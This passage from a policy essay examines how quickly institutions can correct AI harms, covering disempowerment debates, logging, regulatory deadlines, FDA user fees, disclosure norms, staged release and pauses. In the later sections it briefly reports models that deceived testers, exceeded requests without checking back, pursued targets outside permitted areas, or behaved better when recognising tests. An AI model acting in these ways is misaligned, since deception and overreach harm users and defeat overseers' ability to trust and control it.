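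If AI did most of the work, that pressure would weaken. Strikes would not disrupt anything if nobody needed the strikers' work, and a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. AI could also influence what people read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Each loss of influence could speed up the others, since companies with more money can shape opinion and law. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

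Institutions that correct errors also depend on pressure from citizens. A regulator needs money and political support to act against a powerful industry. If citizens lost the influence to provide that support, the regulator would act later or not at all. Past correction times would then underestimate future ones, because correction would slow as the harm grew.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that he sees no reason to expect a critical mass of AIs to collude against people. Because there are cheap copies of leading models, he thinks many people will own AI, with checks and balances between them. He notes that any individual is already powerless against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against one person. This is a good reply to fears of an organised takeover, but it works less well against Kulveit and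 colleagues, who argue that ordinary competition could produce the same result without collusion.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even if people lost their wages, some would still own the companies and land that produced the income, and governments could tax it. He accepts that a small elite might end up with most of the power, but he does not see why it would lose control too unless its AI systems were misaligned. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than the more familiar dangers. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment theory reply that formal ownership may mean little. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The analogy also supports Davidson, because English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, and knew they were losing it.

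Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual harms can wait, because people would have warning, would understand the problem better as it developed, and could use AI to help solve it. The history of social media suggests that warning is not enough. Researchers and the public had voiced concern about Instagram by 2017, and the American states reached their settlement with Meta nine years later.

Organised resistance might shorten such delays. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that theories of gradual decline include the forces that make the harm worse but leave out those that would oppose it. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. But he acknowledges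 that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The writers had bargaining power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that kind of power.

### Where the two sides part

A simple comparison shows what the disagreement is about. An early rule is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × (1 − w) × s × L > C

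Here p is the probability of an irreversible disaster while institutions wait, and w is the chance that a warning comes early enough to prevent it. s is the share of the remaining risk that the rule would remove, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits it delays.

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, and a rule would remove a fifth of that risk. If the chance of a timely warning is 50%, the rule is worth up to $10 billion. If the chance of a warning is 90%, that maximum falls to $2 billion, and if the probability of disaster is also only 0.1%, it falls to $200 million. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much on both probabilities and so disagree about almost any rule.

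Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because there are no similar past events from which to estimate p, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also think that some restrictions would increase the risk, which would make s negative. Their objection is a good reason not to trust any single answer, but governments still have to choose, and one that waits is also betting that p is low or w is high.

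Those who prefer to wait should change their minds if investigators find that AI gave a failed attacker an ability he could not have got elsewhere. Chisholm names another test, which is whether there is a documented harm that existing law cannot address. Evidence that governments had stopped enforcing judgments against AI companies would undermine Davidson's hope of responding later.

People who fear waiting should worry less if highly capable models were free to download for several years and good monitoring found no rise in serious attempted attacks. Attempts are more informative than successful attacks because they are more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast would look weaker if AI took over most AI research and other sciences did not speed up. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also look weaker if a country handed important decisions to AI, found that this served its citizens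 badly, and took the decisions back.

Any of these signs may be easy to dismiss when each change is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that governments would know when the period of fastest change had begun.

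## Speeding up correction or slowing deployment

A trigger helps only if institutions can act quickly once AI reaches it. Governments can prepare by shortening the delays in the correction loop, or they can slow the growth of exposure so that less harm builds up during those delays. Protected incident reporting shortens the detection delay, but someone still has to find the cause, order a remedy and make sure that companies apply it.

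### Finding the cause sooner

Investigators find causes faster when the evidence still exists and they have the power to collect it. Both conditions hold in aviation, where airliners carry recorders and the US National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage and demand the manufacturer's records. The board usually publishes its finding on the cause within two years.

The AI equivalent of a flight recorder is a log of what someone asked the system, which version answered and what the system did next. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this is one of the duties postponed to December 2027. Companies will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. If a model rejects a job applicant in January and a discrimination agency opens an inquiry in September, the employer may already have deleted the log.

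Keeping more logs reduces users' privacy. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it broke the company's privacy promises, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A law could instead make companies keep the version number and time of every answer, and the full text only after a complaint. Investigators would then not have the text of harmful conversations that nobody complained about.

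Investigators also need companies to be frank with them. In a suit for damages, American law lets claimants use the facts the safety board's investigators collect as evidence, but not the board's conclusions. A similar rule for AI would ease the fear of liability McGregor describes but not remove it, because a court could still order a company to hand over its own records. Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to establish the cause. The Raines and OpenAI, for example, have the same chat history but disagree about what it proves.

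### Deciding sooner

A legislature can delegate technical rules to an agency so that each new danger does not need a new statute, but the agency may take years to write them. Kornbluh wants Congress to set deadlines and add default rules that take effect if the agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. Companies that might have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish. The agency issued the last major group of standards in May 1990, the month they were due, but an appeals court struck down part of them two years later.

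An agency can act faster if it has the power to suspend a product before its investigation ends. Italy's data protection authority took ten days to act against ChatGPT and 21 months to finish its inquiry. Kornbluh reports that an expert panel commissioned by California's governor would let the state order a dangerous model shut down and make developers prove beforehand that they can shut it down. A suspension also cuts off everyone who was using the product harmlessly. An expiry date limits this harm, since the agency has to justify the suspension again after, say, 90 days. Officials may still hesitate to switch off something that hospitals and banks rely on, and they cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded.

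In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would write the technical rules, inspect the company and update the rules whenever the technology changed. The government would check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed. The danger is that AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody has tried the full scheme on AI.

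Who chooses an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The White House Accord has AI companies hire their own auditors by 31 December, while the Beyer-Jacobs-Maloy bill would have the government assign the testers. The Gujarat result favours the bill, though measuring smoke is much easier than testing whether a model will deceive its users.

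Agencies can also use AI, for example to group thousands of complaints by likely cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within two months employees told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but an agency that relies on a model made by a company it regulates could overlook faults that the model shares with the company's other products.

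### What happened when drug companies paid for faster reviews

The best evidence that an institution can speed up comes from the FDA. In the years before 1992, the agency took a median of 29 months to review a new drug because it had too few staff, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. Olson (2002) adds that scholars also blamed the agency's fear of approving a drug that later caused a tragedy. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay for reviews and gave the FDA deadlines. The fee rose from $100,000 per application to almost $2.4 million by 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors.

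The agency used the money to hire about 77% more reviewers, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). The Congressional Research Service found that average approval time fell from more than 31 months in 1985–89 to 20.8 months in 1993–96. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, examined all 1,355 new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022. They found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after 2012. Some of the later improvement came from a 2012 law that let more drugs use the fast routes without showing that they were better than existing treatments.

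It is still disputed whether faster approval made drugs less safe. GAO found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the Act were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% in the eight years after it. Within the second period, the rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% for those approved later. The FDA reasonably replied that the numbers were too small to mean much. It approved about 128 drugs in 1993–96, so 1.56% is two drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later, which suggests that reviewers rushed, but FDA officials disputed the data.

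*Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. These drugs also helped patients more, with a median gain equivalent to about 64 days of full health per patient, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. That larger benefit may have justified some loss of safety.

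The larger problem with copying the Act is that it sped up the FDA's approval of drugs but not their withdrawal. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Congress had tied the fees to reviews. GAO reported that food and medical devices received a shrinking share of the agency's budget and that some reviewers skipped training to meet deadlines. Even the time a new drug took to reach patients had hardly changed by 2000, according to *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000), because the review is only the last stage of development. An AI agency funded the same way might license models quickly and still take years to act on complaints.

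Congress corrected part of this in the 2002 renewal of the Act, which let the FDA spend fees on more safety monitoring after approval, with $71 million planned over five years. The Act expires every five years, and this correction is a good argument for expiry dates, because they force legislators to look at the evidence. But each renewal is also a negotiation. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the FDA promises industry a list of priorities in return for fees, and says the reviews have made the relationship between the two sides more cooperative. Critics call this *capture*, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. BIO answers that the fees support the review and not the approval. That is true of each application, but an agency that depends on fees still has a reason to keep the payers content. Congress could reduce the problem by setting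 an AI levy in statute and reserving part of it for investigating harm.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software security researchers have shortened the compliance delay with hardly any help from government. Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period whether or not the maker has fixed it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that publishing a flaw made its maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

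Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, and a fix protects only people who install it. In May 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw because the company had not installed a fix available since March. They took the records of about 147 million people.

The method should work for AI faults that a company can reproduce and repair, such as a phrase that reliably makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. It suits broader faults less well, because no company could be sure of removing a tendency to flatter users within 90 days. Researchers would also need protection from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a model without permission. The 90-day deadline may itself become too short if models find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in one evaluation,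 which OpenAI was then reporting to the software's maintainers.

### Paying victims without proving fault

Institutions can compensate people for a harm before they correct it. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

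The federal vaccine injury compensation program has been slower than Congress intended. The law aims for a decision within 240 days, but federal auditors found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years, because people with injuries not on the program's list still have to prove the cause. A similar fund for AI would have the same difficulty with harms whose cause is hard to prove. It could work for pedestrians hit by driverless cars, where the cause is usually clear, but nobody could yet write a list of criteria for deciding which suicides a chatbot caused.

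No-fault payments may also weaken developers' reason to be careful. Using American data from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that no-fault car insurance laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. An AI fund could counter this by charging each developer more as claims against its products rise, but the developer would then have a reason to dispute every claim, which would bring back some of the delay.

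Mandatory insurance would keep liability tied to fault and ensure there is money to pay claims. If the law required the small firm whose agent answers patients' messages to insure the full cost of an injury, the patient would be paid, and a lower premium could make the safeguard worth buying. But if insurers can't price the risk of a model that changes every few weeks, they may refuse to sell the policy, and the requirement would then amount to a ban. Compulsory cover can also be too cheap. Cohen and Dehejia found that car insurance itself made drivers less careful.

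### Releasing models in stages

All these reforms take time to set up. Meanwhile, developers and governments can slow the growth of exposure, most simply by giving a new model to a few users first. If a fault appears while a thousand people have access, the developer can fix it before a billion do. In June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way and to let officials approve each customer's access, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

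OpenAI did more to slow deployment of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have reached its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, delayed parts of the release and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also restrict their most capable cyber models to vetted users.

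Pre-release testing can find faults before users encounter them. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets outside the permitted area. With its production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI both designed the test and reported the result. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a model may behave better because it recognises a test.

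Cautious deployment also hinders legitimate users. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some honest work, including network defense. A hospital's security team may therefore wait weeks for a tool that would have found weaknesses in its systems. Staged release also misses slow harms, since a month with a thousand testers would not show whether people become lonelier over several years.

### The model OpenAI held back

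On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, after its agents acted in unexpected ways on government websites.

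If OpenAI's account is accurate, this was about as fast as correction can be. The company found a fault, decided what to do and acted on its decision before the public had used the model. GPT-6.2 followed in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new version.

Outsiders could confirm little of this beyond the fact that the model did not appear. They could not see how often it had deceived its testers, what score would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI's own staff went on using it. Other motives are possible. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan that month because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power. Nothing suggests that this shortage was the real reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company short of computing power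 gives up less by delaying a model. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the public learned of the decision from the *Wall Street Journal* before OpenAI confirmed it.

It is even harder to know how many models OpenAI released that should have failed. An outside tester with access to both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 could check whether the fault was gone, and publishing the pass mark in advance would stop OpenAI from changing it later. Without either, we know from one shelved model that OpenAI sometimes holds back a release, but we can't tell whether it does so whenever it should.

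### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) doubt that controlling models can be enough in the long run, because training keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm from whatever AI people already have.

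Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these measures restricts access to AI, so students and scientists lose nothing. But this kind of adaptation lowers the harm per use without slowing the growth in use. If exposure doubles every twenty months, halving the harm per use keeps monthly harm below its old level for only twenty months, and then society has to adapt again.

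In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks how long society has to do this. She observes that a dangerous ability first appears in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. She calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She compares AI with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could guard the large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land.

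Suppose a model that can break into hospital systems appears in January 2027, anyone can download an equivalent a year later, and hospitals need two years to repair their systems. If hospitals started when the first model appeared, attackers would have a year to strike before the repairs were finished. Toner suggests two ways to widen the buffer, which together would close this gap. If testing predicted the ability six months before it appeared, hospitals could start in July 2026, and if developers held back the downloadable version for another six months, hospitals would finish in July 2028, just as it was released.

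Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI improves very quickly or several threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't expect the approach to work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to that.

### Who slows down first?

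A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals, and if its users simply switch, exposure to AI harms barely falls. Under its 2025 safety policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with other laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. President Trump said the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. He had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI's dangers, a first step that does not slow deployment.

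Competitors who agree to hold back products also risk breaking competition law, and AI companies have asked for immunity. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that companies can share safety information without immunity, and that granting it would let the largest ones form a cartel. She also opposes a regulator that deals only with AI, because the industry could capture it more easily than fifty state attorneys general and thousands of private claimants. Her point about capture is strong, but she is less convincing when she argues that investors won't fund a company that discloses catastrophic risks. Anthropic warned investors that it might deploy models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify, and Kornbluh reports that it still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

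A court could in principle stop several rivals at once. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Florida has a pending motion for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

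The nonprofits' request is so broad that a judge is unlikely to grant it before trial, and it would not bind Chinese developers. It would also keep people on today's models even if later ones were safer. Florida's request avoids the last problem because a safer model could still pass review.

The suit may also discourage honesty. The nonprofits quote warnings by the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Courts should hear such evidence, but if only the candid companies are sued over their warnings, the others will learn to say less. Legislators could make this less likely by requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of risk assessments, and by setting heavier penalties for those that hide a danger than for those that report one.

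### Shortening a 48-month loop

A hypothetical chatbot sometimes tells parents to give a feverish child too much paracetamol. Poison centres take ten months to notice that several parents had consulted a chatbot. Researchers need another eighteen months to obtain the conversations and show that the advice caused the overdoses. The regulator then spends fourteen months writing a rule, and overdoses take six more months to fall because other companies have built the same model into their apps. All these figures are invented, as are the months that each reform saves.

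| Delay | Now (months) | Reform | After reform (months) | Saved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | Protected reporting for clinicians and engineers | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution | 18 | Required logs, and investigators who can demand them | 6 | 12 |
| Decision | 14 | Power to suspend advice on doses while the regulator writes a rule | 5 | 9 |
| Compliance | 6 | A fixed deadline for every app that uses the model | 2 | 4 |

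If chatbot use doubles every twenty months, the loop has to take less than 29 months for regulators to keep the harm stable by adjusting their rules. No single reform achieves that, and the only pair that does is logs with investigators plus the power to suspend, which shortens the loop to 27 months. Logs and protected reporting would leave it at 31. Shortening the loop by 44%, to 27 months, cuts the total harm over the loop by 64%, from about 123 times the initial monthly harm to about 45 times.

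There is little room for delay. If investigators needed nine months instead of six to find the cause, the loop would take 30 months and exceed the limit.

Slower growth could make up the difference. The original 48-month loop would be short enough if use doubled every 34 months instead of every 20, but that would be a drastic slowdown. With logs and investigators alone, the loop takes 36 months, and staged release would only need to stretch the doubling time to 25 months.
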